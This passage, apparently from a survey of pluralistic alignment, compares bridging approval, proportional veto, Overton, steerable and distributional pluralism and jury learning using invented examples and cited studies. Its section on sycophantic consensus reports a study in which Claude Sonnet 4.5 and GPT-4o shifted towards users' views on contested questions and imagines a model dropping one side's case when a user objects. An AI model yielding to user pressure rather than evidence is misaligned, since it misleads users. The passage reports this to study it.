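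For a chatbot, the items could be the views that an answer sets out. Suppose all 15 residents with limited mobility approve of the closure with exemptions. The guarantee covers them only if 100/k is 15 or less, where k is the number of views in the answer. A group needs 34 people if the answer lists three views, as S does, 17 if it lists six, and 15 if it lists seven. The answer would therefore have to list at least seven views, which is a lot for a chat reply. S includes the exemptions because its writer thought of them, not because the guarantee required it.

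Even with seven views, the guarantee is weak because one satisfied member is enough. Six of the 15 support a plain closure, so a list that includes that view could meet the requirement for the whole group without mentioning exemptions. Revel and colleagues reply that common algorithms don't produce such perverse lists in practice. Their results are consistent with this, as far more users ended up with a comment they approved of. Stronger versions of the requirement also exist.

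Stray and colleagues suggest a related method for deciding which sides an answer should include. They like that it represents people rather than ideas, so it includes a position when enough people hold it. But it will also include a false belief or a hateful view if enough people share it. They accept some exceptions, such as incitement to violence, and a developer would need a separate test for these.

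### Blocking the worst options

A place on the list doesn't protect a minority from hostile items elsewhere on it, and a single answer has no list. Chooi and colleagues propose a different guarantee for choosing one statement, the proportional veto core. It gives every coalition of people a veto in proportion to its size, whether or not anyone has recognised them as a group. A coalition T can block statement a if all its members prefer every statement in some set S to a, and

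μ(S) > 1 − |T|/n + ε

Here |T|/n is the coalition's share of the population, and μ(S) is the chance that a statement drawn from some agreed source, such as a language model, belongs to S. The small margin ε makes blocking slightly harder. The core is the set of statements that no coalition can block.

If ε is zero, a coalition of 30% can block a statement when all its members prefer more than 70% of the possible statements to it. The 15 residents with limited mobility would all have to prefer more than 85% of them to it. If a model produced P, Q, R and S equally often, these residents couldn't block any of them, because the other three would make up only 75%. If it produced seven answers equally often, they could block one that they all ranked last.

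A simple procedure always finds a statement in the core. People take turns striking out the statements they like least, each removing an equal share, and any statement left at the end is in the core. When there are too many possible statements to list, the procedure uses random samples of statements and people.

Whoever chooses the source of the statements also decides how much a minority can veto. Chooi and colleagues imagine a model that writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and insults a minority the other 1%. Even a small minority can veto the insult, whereas under the Schulze method, a slight majority for the insult would make it the winner if people see the neutral statements as interchangeable. But if half of the model's statements were hostile, a minority of 10% could veto only the worst of them.

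In the paper's tests, the sampling method reliably found statements in or near the core, while the Schulze method and plurality voting sometimes chose statements well outside it. Statements that a language model wrote to find common ground also did well, unless the model was a poor match for the population. ChatGPT simulated all the preferences, so the tests provide little evidence of how real minorities would use a veto.

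The veto addresses two of the problems above, because even groups that nobody recognised can use it, and it can block a statement that the larger groups jointly prefer. But it doesn't prevent vague answers, because most people would probably rank an answer like R somewhere in the middle, so few coalitions could block it.

### Whether Collective Constitutional AI protected its smaller group

People disagree about whether bridging has protected a minority in practice. Huang and colleagues chose their principles by group-aware consensus, which they say helps to guard against the "tyranny of the majority". Caputo calls the same process "a kind of rule by the majority" and says the Polis results include many divisive statements on which the majority won. Polis sorted people into opinion groups of 708 and 386, which add up to more than the 1,002 participants the paper reports. The two groups disagreed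 strongly about whether an AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and whether it should put the common good above individual rights.

On the narrow question, Polis's estimates support Huang and colleagues. The cut-off meant that an estimated 72% or more of the smaller group agreed with each statement that got in, so the larger group could not have imposed a principle that most of the smaller one rejected. Neither of the disputed statements appears in the final constitution. The researchers had started the vote with 21 statements of their own and marked eight as potentially controversial. Of those eight, only the one on conspiracy theories has a clear counterpart in the constitution.

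But leaving a statement out also favours one side. When the rule that the AI should put marginalised communities first was left out, its opponents got what they wanted without having to win a vote. The principle on accessibility for disabled people got through because hardly anyone opposed it. The method seems to serve minorities well only when few other people object to their requests.

Cross-group approval could also miss a minority within both groups. Suppose 14% of each group opposed a statement and everyone else agreed with it. The score would be 0.86 × 0.86, or about 0.74, just above the cut-off of 0.723. Those 14% could include every member of an ethnic or religious minority. Huang and colleagues had no data on race, and for privacy and ethical reasons they didn't break down the votes by the demographic details they did have, so nobody can tell from the published analysis whether this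 happened.

Caputo is therefore right that the constitution binds people who disagree with parts of it, even though its contents weren't chosen by simple majority rule. One remedy the essay considers is a form of steerable pluralism, in which people set the values of the AI they use, but this wouldn't help with a rule that has to be the same for everyone.

### Equal treatment and existing power

A score that counts every relevant group may still be unfair if it treats unequal groups equally. Stray and colleagues discuss this objection, citing the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon. Formal equality applies the same rule to everyone, which, according to the objection, preserves the status quo where one group already dominates another. For example, an answer about a rent freeze that landlords and tenants approve of equally might leave the landlords' advantages alone. Stray and colleagues take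 the objection seriously but think it seldom succeeds against maximum equal approval, and give three replies.

They argue that less powerful groups are often minorities, and that equal approval gives a smaller side more weight per person. In the car-free example, each of the 40 opponents counts one and a half times as much as each of the 60 supporters. This is an advantage over majority rule, but only for a minority that forms one of the sides, and the residents with limited mobility don't form one. Some minorities, however, are powerful. On a question about taxing the wealthy, if the sides were the wealthy and everyone else, equal approval would give the most weight per person to people who already have plenty of influence.

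Another reply is that favouring one side, even the weaker one, would drive the other away from a shared source of information and make every other dispute harder to resolve. This practical argument depends on whether equal approval keeps people's trust, which the published study didn't test over time. People who feel that an even-handed answer ignores how badly off they are may also leave, and a survey that records only the two main sides could easily miss them. The risk of driving people away is a reason to value a shared source, but not evidence that the source is fair to this group.

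Their remaining reply is that the sides often disagree about which of them has more power, so a developer who tried to correct for power would first have to settle that dispute. Giving both sides equal weight is a reasonable starting point when each sees itself as the victim. This is probably the best of the three replies for national politics, where a company's judgment about who is oppressed would be a political act. It is weaker where the inequality is easy to check. Nobody seriously disputes that closing the centre to cars would be harder on someone who can't walk far. Stray and colleagues accept that giving one side's approval more weight may sometimes be justified, but they don't say how a developer would recognise those cases.

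## When consensus is the wrong goal

Even a score that counted every group fairly might reward the wrong thing. Stray and colleagues make a case for common approval that has three premises:

- People who disagree about politics need at least one source of information that they all trust.
- People trust a source if they approve of how it handles their disagreements.
- A public in which each hostile group trusts only its own source is worse off than one that shares a source.

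If all of this is true, developers should train some widely used models to win approval from every side.

Professional fact-checking shows why trust matters. Bertani and colleagues cite evidence that it makes people's beliefs more accurate, but also a 2019 survey in which about half of Americans, and far more Republicans than Democrats, thought fact-checkers were biased. A source can therefore be accurate and still lose one side's trust. The other two premises have weaker support, since PARETO measured approval and trust in one sitting, and there is little evidence that chatbots are splitting the public. The more serious objections, however, are to the goal itself.

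### A law that both parties accept

In a hypothetical country, the law lets farm owners force people who owe them money to work off the debt. The two main parties disagree about taxes and schools, but both accept this law. Two generations later, nearly everyone considers it a disgrace.

Of 1,000 adults, 450 support one party and 450 support the other. The remaining 100 are debtors working under the law. They belong to neither party, and all of them want the law repealed. A developer tests three answers to the question "Is the law fair?"

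**Approval in the imagined country (invented figures)**

| Answer | Party A (450) | Party B (450) | Debtors (100) | Lowest of the two parties | Lowest of the law's supporters and opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defends the law | 80% | 80% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Sets out the cases for and against repeal | 40% | 40% | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Argues for repeal | 4% | 4% | 100% | 4% | 4% |

If the groups are the two parties, the answer defending the law wins easily. It also wins a plain count of approvals, so bridging does no better here than majority rule. If the developer instead divides people by their view of this law, the answer that presents both cases wins, because the 100 opponents then count as much as the 900 supporters.

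Stray and colleagues divide people issue by issue, which is an advantage, but they chose issues on which American opinion is most divided. A law with 90% support and no party against it would probably not be included.

### Approval and truth

People sometimes approve of false claims and reject true ones. A model shouldn't tell people false things, so approval can't be the only test of an answer. Stray and colleagues accept that approval doesn't make a claim true, but reply that most real controversies involve values as well as facts. They also suspect that many apparent disputes of fact are about which sources to believe.

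Stray and colleagues also hypothesize that people will object to misleading arguments from the other side, so a misleading answer will lose their approval and the point of equal approval will shift towards accuracy. For example, if a chatbot claimed that closing a city centre to cars had doubled the shops' trade, opponents of the closure would have good reason to check. The researchers leave testing this hypothesis to future work.

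The nearest tests come from fact-checking. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) found that small, politically balanced groups of laypeople agreed closely with professional fact-checkers about 207 news articles that Facebook had flagged for checking. *Interactive Crowdsourcing to Fact-check Politicians* reports two experiments, with 180 and 240 people, in which participants judged 20 political statements, saw other people's judgments and then revised their own. Only those who saw judgments from a politically mixed group became more accurate than a control group.

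Neither result shows that hostility itself helps. Martel (2024) describes the usual worry that partisans will report posts because they come from the other side, not because they are false. But Martel, Allen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political motives help rather than hinder crowdsourced fact-checking* that political motives and the wish to be accurate work separately, so more partisan people may often be more accurate.

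An invented example shows how political motives could help people flag false posts. Suppose someone normally flags 30% of false posts and 5% of true ones, but dislike of the other party raises those figures to 54% and 13% for that party's posts. Out of 100 false and 100 true posts from that party, this person catches 24 more of the false ones and wrongly flags 8 more of the true ones. Martel, Allen and colleagues tested their theory with a survey and data from Community Notes, and concluded that political motives help on balance.

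Cross-group approval may be better at blocking false claims than at approving true ones. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the feature in different languages, cites evidence that notes with "helpful" status tend to be accurate, at least on some subjects. It also cites a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation failed to win enough agreement to appear. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) suggests that good sourcing helps notes win agreement across parties, but it evidently isn't always enough.

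Stray and colleagues' hypothesis is therefore plausible for errors that favour one side, but bridging approval gives no protection against errors that both sides share. Suppose both parties in the imagined country wrongly believe that harvests would fail without the debtors' labour. Neither party gains anything by checking, and both approve the false claim. A developer would need to check facts separately, however well the answer scored.

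### Rights

If the debtors have a right not to be forced to work, the fact that 900 people are comfortable with the law doesn't weaken that right. A model that describes the right only in terms its opponents approve of makes the right depend on those opponents. Ovadya and Thorburn report a related view, that some divides shouldn't be bridged because one of the groups is abhorrent or doesn't respect human rights. They cite the philosopher Avishai Margalit's *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* and leave open how to tell when bridging is appropriate.

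This objection also applies to the answer that sets out both cases, because that answer treats a person's freedom as one of two positions a reader might take. The debtors could fairly resent this, even though most of them approve of the answer.

Stray and colleagues defend including views that many people find dangerous. They argue that leaving out a view is probably a mistake if enough people hold it to create a recognisable controversy, because factions that democratic processes exclude are likely to attack democracy itself. That is a good reason to describe what the law's defenders think, but not to present their view as equally sound.

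The better reply is that someone has to write the list of rights. In the imagined country, the developer belongs to the generation that accepts the law and would probably leave the debtors' freedom off the list. A general principle, such as a ban on forced labour, might have exposed the injustice early, but people who saw nothing wrong with the law could have read an exception for debt into the ban. A fixed list of rights is still worth having because it protects people against majorities that change their minds, but it offers little protection against a mistake that its writers share.

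### Conflict and social change

Ovadya and Thorburn also discuss critics, including the sociologist Lewis Coser, who see conflict as a driver of social change. The objection is that bridging reduces conflict and so may delay justified changes that come about through conflict, even destructive conflict. Another critic they quote, Austin Clyde, warns that bridging could "interfere with important processes" that a democracy may need to find the best way forward.

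In the imagined country, a campaign for repeal would probably begin with strikes and pamphlets that both parties disliked. The argument for repeal starts with a score of 4%, which can rise only as members of both parties change their minds. A bridging system would therefore reward the argument only after it had largely won. This could do real damage on a social media feed, because people might never see the campaign.

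But conflict can also drive unjustified change, and the farm owners can organise too. Ovadya and Thorburn want to improve conflict, not remove it, and they ask critics to compare bridging with what platforms do now. A feed that maximises engagement rewards outrage from anyone, and debtors with little money and no party might not benefit from that either.

Reducing conflict is also hard to define. Ovadya and Thorburn cite a study in which one intervention lowered partisan animosity while raising support for partisan violence. We would need evidence to know whether bridging would slow a campaign like the debtors', and the answer probably depends on what the score controls. A chatbot that answers questions has less power than a feed over what people notice, and it can include the case for repeal long before either party accepts it.

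### Rawls, Habermas and Mouffe

Stray and colleagues draw on two philosophers of agreement, John Rawls and Jürgen Habermas. Rawls asks which principles of justice people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he adds the idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies accept the same basic principles, each for their own moral reasons, but can still disagree about most other things. Habermas holds that a norm is valid if everyone it affects could agree to it in a rational discussion, according to Zaghouani's summary in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026).

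Stray and colleagues say that equal approval satisfies the veil of ignorance because it treats the two sides symmetrically. That describes the rule fairly, but the people who rate the answers know who they are. In the imagined country, 900 of the 1,000 people know that they are not debtors. Behind a veil, each would face a one in ten chance of being a debtor, and the law would look much worse to them. It would probably also fail Habermas's test, because the debtors are among the people it affects.

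An overlapping consensus must also rest on moral reasons, while a bridging score counts approval given for any reason, including indifference. Rawls and Habermas therefore offer less support for bridging than for the idea that people on all sides deserve equal standing.

Mouffe (2000), in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, rejects the ideal of rational consensus that Rawls and Habermas share. She argues that some conflicts between values have no rational solution, so ending a discussion always excludes some possibilities, and power helps to determine which. Every consensus, in her view, is "a temporary result of a provisional hegemony", meaning that some group's dominance keeps it in place for a while. Presenting it as the neutral or reasonable view hides what it excludes. In *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*, Mouffe complains that liberal theorists recognise many values but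 imagine that they form a harmonious whole.

Mouffe's alternative, agonistic pluralism, aims to turn enemies, whom people want to destroy, into adversaries, whose ideas they fight but whose right to defend those ideas they accept. Compromises are possible, but only as pauses in a continuing contest. Mouffe warns that too much emphasis on consensus makes people apathetic, or drives them towards identities and causes that democratic politics can't handle. If she is right, a single agreeable source could push people away from politics or from each other, which partly reverses the argument about fragmentation.

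The imagined country fits this account well. The parties' agreement on debt labour favours the owners, and a model that defends the law presents that agreement as common sense. The debtors aren't even adversaries in the debate, since no party represents them.

However, Mouffe's theory also requires a consensus. Adversaries must share a commitment to liberty and equality, though they may interpret these very differently. Mouffe calls this a "conflictual consensus". The owners could defend the law as freedom of contract while the debtors attacked it as bondage. An answer that argued both positions forcefully and treated both groups as legitimate opponents would come close to what Mouffe wants, and it would also satisfy a bridging rule that identified the sides correctly.

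The warning about apathy is an interpretation, and some evidence points the other way. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) cites studies in which structured discussion left people better informed, more tolerant of opposing views and more confident that they could influence politics. It argues that deliberation works by transforming disagreement, not by suppressing it. But participants in those studies took part in discussions, which is very different from reading a chatbot's answer.

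### Agreement as a target for deliberation

Some defenders of deliberation also object to aiming at agreement. Their main example is the Habermas Machine, which searches for group statements that participants will endorse. In tests with more than 5,700 people in the United Kingdom, participants tended to prefer its statements to those of human mediators. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe (2025) accepts that AI can help people deliberate but questions what kind of agreement such a machine produces and whom it includes.

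According to Zaghouani, Volpe argues that Habermas treats some consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discussion, never as the goal that a discussion should be built to reach. *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025), a blog post about an article in *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, reports that Habermas thought the researchers had misunderstood his theory. Google DeepMind said it had no intention of using the name in future.

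When people agree after exchanging reasons, their agreement is some evidence that the reasons are good. A system that searches for wording people will endorse can produce the same agreement without that exchange. If members of the two parties used such a system to discuss debt labour, they might quickly agree on a statement that the law should stay but debtors should be treated humanely, without any of them having to justify the law to a debtor.

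The best reply is that the Habermas Machine does more than search for wording. Participants can criticise its drafts, and in tests, groups were less divided afterwards. That answers part of the objection, provided that the people with most to lose take part.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, are concerned with agreement between a model and its user. They argue that ordinary RLHF teaches models to agree with whoever is talking. If supporters and opponents of a policy each hear their own view back, the model's answers look varied across the population, but no individual meets any disagreement. Vishwarupe and colleagues ask for three habits in conversation:

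- **Scoping**: the model says where a view is partial or limited.
- **Signalling**: it points out conflicts between values when a user's view is contested.
- **Repair**: it changes its position because of new evidence or arguments, not because the user insists.

Vishwarupe and colleagues developed a score for repair and tested it on 198 cases with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 with GPT-4o. Both models shifted towards users' views on contested questions, and their revisions scored poorly for quality. The test was small, and the researchers concede that people may disagree about which revisions count as principled.

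This problem shows a gap in tests that rate one answer at a time, though it is not really an argument against bridging, which has both sides judge the same answer. A model could begin with a balanced account of debt labour, then drop the case for repeal as soon as a farm owner objected. A developer could partly close this gap by asking people from both sides to rate whole conversations, including ones in which the user pushes back.

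### Endorsing one statement or approving an account of the dispute

Most of these objections apply more strongly when both sides must endorse the same statement than when they only need to approve of an answer that describes their dispute.

**How the objections apply to two kinds of bridging**

| Objection | Both sides endorse one statement | Both sides approve an answer that sets out the dispute |
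|---|---|---|
| Truth | Shared errors pass, and disputed truths fail | Shared errors still pass, and false balance is possible |
| Rights | A right needs its opponents' agreement | The right appears as one view among others |
| Social change | New demands fail until both sides accept them | New demands can appear early if the developer looks for them |
| Agonism | The statement hides the conflict | The conflict is visible, but someone has chosen the sides |
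| Deliberation | Endorsement can replace the exchange of reasons | The reasons are visible, at least in the first reply |

The objections about truth and rights still largely apply when the target changes from endorsement to approval. Addressing them requires checks that approval can't override, such as verified facts and a short list of protected rights. The other three objections become a narrower concern about whose case the answer includes.

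However, bridging alone does not make a model describe disagreements. In the imagined country, the answer that presents both cases loses by 40 points when the groups are the two parties. PARETO's balanced answers did well partly because each issue already had two recognised sides. A developer who wants disagreement to stay visible should therefore require answers to show it, and use approval to choose among those that do.

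### Systems that report disagreement

Some recent designs treat a failure to agree as a result worth reporting. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) propose using language models to write summaries of public opinion that show irreconcilable tensions as well as common ground, along with the reasons and emotions behind people's views. They compare these summaries to a compass, which helps people find their way without prescribing a route. They warn against using the summaries to make binding decisions.

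Zaghouani suggests a more specific format, in which each draft summary would have to represent the major groups of opinion, include at least one minority criticism and contain a "tension" line that names an unresolved conflict of values. The system would choose between drafts with a score that adds up predicted endorsement, coverage and diversity, then subtracts a penalty for leaving out important criticisms. Participants could also challenge any clause that misrepresented them, and people from under-represented groups could make more challenges. The proposal includes a plan for testing the format but no results, so it is unclear how well it would work.

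In *KITA AI*, Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026) built a system for policymakers that reports disagreement as a finding. A language model first lists stakeholders, each with a demographic identity and values, unless the user supplies the list. Agents playing these stakeholders then propose policies and attack each other's proposals. An objection must quote the argument it attacks, and it stands if nobody answers it. A proposal survives only if the debate resolves the arguments against it. The final report assesses each position by several standards, which can include ethical traditions and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

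If the agents don't converge, the report explains where they differ and whom each policy would affect. In a dispute about debt labour, this would help a legislator more than a compromise on working hours. The paper describes ways to test the system, such as rerunning past policy debates using only information from before they ended, but gives no performance figures.

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn that the output carries the biases of the underlying models and is not a public consultation. They also note that later stages can't recover the views of a group missing from the list of stakeholders. In the imagined country, a model trained on what the two parties had written might list farm owners, shopkeepers and taxpayers, but no debtors. The agents could then disagree at length about the price of grain without any of them asking for repeal.

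## Which target suits which disagreement

A legislator may want a report on where people differ. Other users want advice, a verdict, an estimate or an essay, and a target that suits one of these can ruin another.

### Seven requests

One of the PARETO prompts asks whether abortion should be legal. If the user hasn't stated a view, the best default is probably an answer that sets out the main positions in wording both sides approve of about equally. Stray and colleagues found that such answers exist, although abortion was one of the harder issues. Pooled preference tends to follow whichever side supplied more ratings. A jury has a similar weakness, since its makeup largely determines the verdict on a pure question of value. A distributional model would argue for a ban in some conversations and against it in others, and a steerable model would not yet have a user's view to follow.

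A pregnant user deciding what to do is asking a different question from whether abortion should be legal. *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?* (Moats and Ganguly, 2024) quotes a participant in a public consultation who wanted support from someone who would give all the information and not push any option. That is only one person's wish, but people who disagree about abortion law could easily share it, and bridging is good at finding this kind of agreement.

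Suppose a user asks whether shops lost trade after the neighbouring city closed its centre, and the two sides give opposite answers. If trade figures exist, the model should report them, whoever objects. None of the six targets guarantees this. Coverage risks false balance, a distributional model gives the wrong answer as often as residents believe it, and a steerable model could give each side its own answer. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) argues that one general standard works well for factual questions but often doesn't suit users who want lifestyle or career advice. That seems right, provided the people who set the standard check the facts.

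Bridging can still help choose, among accurate answers, one whose wording opponents find fair, but it shouldn't decide which figures are right. Bertani and colleagues found that when Community Notes switched to bridging, the estimated helpfulness of its notes stayed about the same. Where raters are too few, Andreou and Sirivianos recommend fact-checking that doesn't depend on bridging.

Steering works best for advice within a religious tradition. An Orthodox Jewish user might ask whether they may ride an automatic lift on the Sabbath. The user has chosen the standard, so it doesn't matter whether people outside the tradition approve. A pooled reward model would mostly reflect raters who don't keep the Sabbath, and a distributional model of Jewish opinion would show what people think or do rather than whether the tradition permits the ride.

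But rabbis disagree about these lifts. Sorensen and colleagues point out that an ethical framework may allow only one faithful answer, while a population can still disagree. An Overton window may help in that case. The model should therefore stay within the tradition but cover its main rulings. Wu and Bodhwani propose a benchmark for such coverage. Members of each group would say which views they consider relevant or defensible, so a model would get no credit for a stereotype that nobody in the group supports.

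A platform that must decide whether a reclaimed slur is toxic needs a verdict on each comment. Jury learning suits this because in a simple majority vote, ordinary raters would outvote the people the slur targets. Bridging between left and right would probably measure the wrong division and might produce no verdict. Coverage would explain the dispute without settling it, and a distributional model might remove a comment one day and keep an identical one the next. Steering works only if readers can set their own filters, which removes the need for a common verdict.

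Some rules have to hold for every user, such as a rule on whether the model may ever say which party it would vote for. Steering and distributional matching can't supply a single rule, and coverage only lists the options. A majority vote is adequate when people mostly agree, but bridging is better when they don't, because the rule also binds the losing side. With bridging, the developer needs a fallback in case no option wins enough approval. A jury makes sense if the rule would burden one group in particular.

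In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways for the public to shape AI behaviour. One team evaluated guidelines with an approach based on Community Notes, and another used social choice theory to select a slate of opinions. Moats and Ganguly question the programme's assumptions that participation should concern one general model and that the public should agree on abstract principles. They suggest building smaller models for particular uses. This would reduce the number of rules that must apply to everyone, though a company with one popular chatbot would still need some.

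A request to estimate how a population would answer a survey calls for distributional matching. Steerable models can contribute if the developer weights each group's predicted answers by its share of the population:

P(y) = Σ w_g × P(y | g)

In the car-free example, 40% of residents with limited mobility and 63.5% of the others support the closure, so the estimate is 0.15 × 40% + 0.85 × 63.5%, or about 60%. A jury model could also help if it reported the jurors' predicted votes instead of a verdict. Bridging, coverage and pooled preference all discard the shares the user wants.

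Finally, a student preparing for a debate might ask for the strongest case against the closure, which a steerable model can write. Coverage would add the other side, bridging would penalise the essay because supporters of the closure dislike it, and a distributional model would often argue the wrong case. In PARETO, people strongly disliked 14% of the one-sided answers they read and 4% of the balanced ones, but none of them had asked for a one-sided answer. A better test is whether the essay argues the requested case well and without false claims.

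### Six targets and five kinds of disagreement

In the table, E marks a judgment that rests at least partly on experiments, and A marks one that rests only on argument or invented examples.

**How each target handles each kind of disagreement**

| Target | Taste | Fact | Value | Conflict of interest | Harm or offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging approval | Tends to be bland (A) | Counters some errors, blocks some truths (E) | Good for default answers (E) | Protects only the groups it counts (A) | Good for shared rules, poor for verdicts (A) |
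| Average or majority preference | Usually good enough (A) | Good if raters check the facts (A) | Follows the larger side (A) | Can outvote those with most at stake (A) | Averages can beat majority votes (E) |
| Overton pluralism | Too long (A) | Risks false balance (A) | Good for explaining a dispute (E) | Shows who gains and who loses (A) | Explains but doesn't decide (A) |
| Steerable pluralism | Good (E) | Facts shouldn't vary by user (A) | Good on request, but may stereotype (E) | Good for arguing one party's case (A) | Good for personal filters (A) |
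| Distributional pluralism | Good for variety (E) | Measures belief, not truth (A) | Good for surveys, poor for advice (E) | Measures support, not stakes (A) | Weak at spotting contested cases (E) |
| Jury learning | More than most cases need (A) | Real, balanced panels did well (E) | The seats largely decide (A) | Can give extra seats to those affected (A) | Good for verdicts (E) |

Only 11 of the 30 cells have experimental support, and none of those is in the column on conflicts of interest. Ordinary rating data can't fill this gap, since paid raters seldom have a personal stake. Most of the experiments also tested one target at a time, so a "good" in one row doesn't mean the target beat the others.

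### What decides the choice

It makes sense to start with the facts, because a question that evidence has settled doesn't need a vote. Many disputes, like the car-free one, mix facts with values, and the developer can use a separate target for the part about values.

The choice then depends largely on whether one outcome must bind everyone. If it must, steering and distributional matching are unsuitable, and Sorensen and colleagues say that randomness is undesirable when a model's behaviour needs tight control. If nothing has to bind everyone, a single widely approved answer may needlessly leave users worse off. The conservatives whose approval fell by 26% on abortion were reading a balanced answer that a user could have asked the model to change.

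Bridging between fixed sides works only if the developer knows what the sides are. Stray and colleagues could ask their participants, but a chatbot gets many questions on which nobody has surveyed opinion. Community Notes infers positions from past ratings, and Andreou and Sirivianos want it to use more than one dimension. Juries need even more information, including enough ratings from the people in each kind of seat. When the developer doesn't know which groups matter, a method that finds them from people's votes on the question itself is safer, such as the clustering in OvertonBench or a justified representation rule.

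The cost of error matters most for verdicts. Suppose p is the probability that a comment is harmful, K is the cost of wrongly keeping it and R is the cost of wrongly removing it. Removal has the lower expected cost when

p > R / (R + K)

If wrongly removing a comment is three times as bad as wrongly keeping it, the platform should remove it only when the probability that it should come down is above 75%. With a reclaimed slur, both errors may harm the same minority, by leaving abuse up or removing friendly speech. Other raters are little affected by either error and may misjudge how harmful each one is, which is a good argument for giving that minority extra jury seats. When errors do little harm, as with the length of a poem, pooled preference is fine.

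### Combined designs

Several of the seven requests need more than one target. Wu and Bodhwani ask developers who combine consensus or welfare goals with pluralistic ones to report both the intended benefit and any change in coverage or in how well the model matches real opinion.

A developer who wants a list of k views can choose the ones with the highest total cross-group approval, subject to justified representation. That requirement doesn't protect a group that is too small. In the imagined country with debt labour, 136 of the 1,000 adults approve of the answer that argues for repeal, which is enough only if the list has at least eight views. A longer list protects smaller groups, but it is also more likely to include a view that other groups dislike.

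Another design uses bridging to choose shared rules and lets users steer the model within them. For a prompt x and a requested view a, the model gives

y* = the answer most faithful to a, among the answers to x that obey every shared rule

This fits Sorensen and colleagues' argument that any guardrails on a model need to leave room for customisation. The remaining conflict is over the scope of the rules. The public constitution from "Collective Constitutional AI" includes a rule that the model should be as unbiased as possible on any topic, which would rule out the student's essay. The developer could limit that rule to default answers, but the public didn't vote on such an exception.

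Steering can also affect answers that are supposed to be balanced. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) reports that models cover fewer views when a user's belief is revealed. A developer could check for this by asking the same question with and without a stated belief and comparing how many views the answers cover.

A developer can also combine coverage with equal approval by discarding candidates that leave out too many views, then choosing the remaining answer with the highest approval in its least satisfied group. PARETO's balanced answers are a simple version with two views. GPT-5.4 first wrote a case for each side, then condensed both into an answer of at most 150 words. The order of the two sides alternated across the prompts, so neither gained from its position.

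Requiring coverage can lower approval. The lowest group score falls by 5 points in the car-free example, where S replaces R, and by 40 in the imagined country when the groups are the two parties. Space is also limited, and ten views in 150 words would get 15 words each. The developer has to decide how much approval and brevity to give up for each extra view.

Modular Pluralism, which Feng, Sorensen and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an early attempt to serve all three pluralistic targets with one system. It combines a general language model with smaller models that each represent a community. As Fu and colleagues describe it, a summary model merges the communities' outputs into one answer that covers their views. The same parts can also produce a steered answer, by relying on the community that fits the request, or a distribution of answers, by mixing the communities' predictions:

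P(y | x) = Σ α_k × P_k(y | x)

Here α_k is the weight on community k, and the weights sum to 1. Wu and Bodhwani warn that the mixture estimates public opinion only if the communities divide the population properly and the weights match the communities' sizes.

Modular Pluralism did well on the original tests of coverage, which used software to check whether answers implied values from an existing list and had people or GPT-4 choose the more pluralistic of two answers. Poole-Dayan and colleagues object that such tests don't measure how much of the real range of opinion an answer covers. Wu and Bodhwani list Modular Pluralism under steerable and distributional pluralism but not Overton pluralism, for which they require a set of views that real people support.

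Later systems used similar designs for professional roles in healthcare and for national cultures. Running several models for each answer adds complexity and delay. The small model that Fu and colleagues trained for coverage avoids this overhead, and it beat Modular Pluralism on both of their main tests. The modular design makes it easier to see which communities the system includes, but if a community has no model, changing the weights can't restore its views. The developer also still has to decide which of the three targets suits each request.

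### Comparisons on the same prompts and people

No 2025 or 2026 study seems to train models on bridging approval and on a rival target using the same prompts and raters. A few studies make narrower comparisons.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate 1,761 answers to prompts related to gender, with about three raters per answer. The researchers then trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings, using five ways of handling disagreement.

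**Change in toxicity after training, averaged over seven models**

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings, kept separate | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating worked best, and averaging was close behind. The full-consensus rule in the last row did poorly, but it doesn't test bridging because it ignored which groups the raters belonged to. It also discarded most of the data, since raters disagreed on about 85% of the answers, and this may explain the weak result. The amount of data can't explain every difference, though, because averaging reduced toxicity much more than using one rater did, and both leave a single rating per answer.

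Ali and colleagues also found that models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, less than half the gap between keeping all ratings and taking a majority vote. For this outcome, the rule for combining ratings seems to have mattered more than the choice of raters. But GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity, and nobody asked the groups whether they approved of the trained models' answers.

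*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) provides the closest evidence on the reclaimed slur. It compares models trained to detect sexism in Arabic comments using majority labels, the spread of labels on each comment, or individual annotators' labels. The two alternatives to majority labels made no reliable difference to a standard accuracy score in any of 16 comparisons and reliably changed the overall match with annotators in only five. Models trained on the spread matched annotators better on contested comments but worse on unanimous ones, and they treated too many comments as contested. A platform that abandons majority labels may therefore gain accuracy on reclaimed slurs and lose some on plain abuse.

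PARETO comes closest to comparing bridging with coverage, because the same people said whether they approved of an answer and whether it included their view. The balanced answer did best at winning equal agreement from both sides, on both approval and inclusion. With only two sides, however, the two targets hardly differ. OvertonBench includes many more views, but Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared it with a study of political slant that used different raters. They also note that nobody had directly tested whether MaxMin-RLHF or Collective Constitutional AI improves the range of views a model represents.

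A proper comparison would generate answers to the same requests under all six targets and have the same pool of people rate them. It would measure approval in each group, whether people feel represented, fidelity to the requested view, distance from real survey frequencies and factual accuracy. Each target would probably score best on its own measure, so the study would also need outcomes that no target directly rewards, such as whether readers can explain the other side's case afterwards and whether they still use the model a month later.

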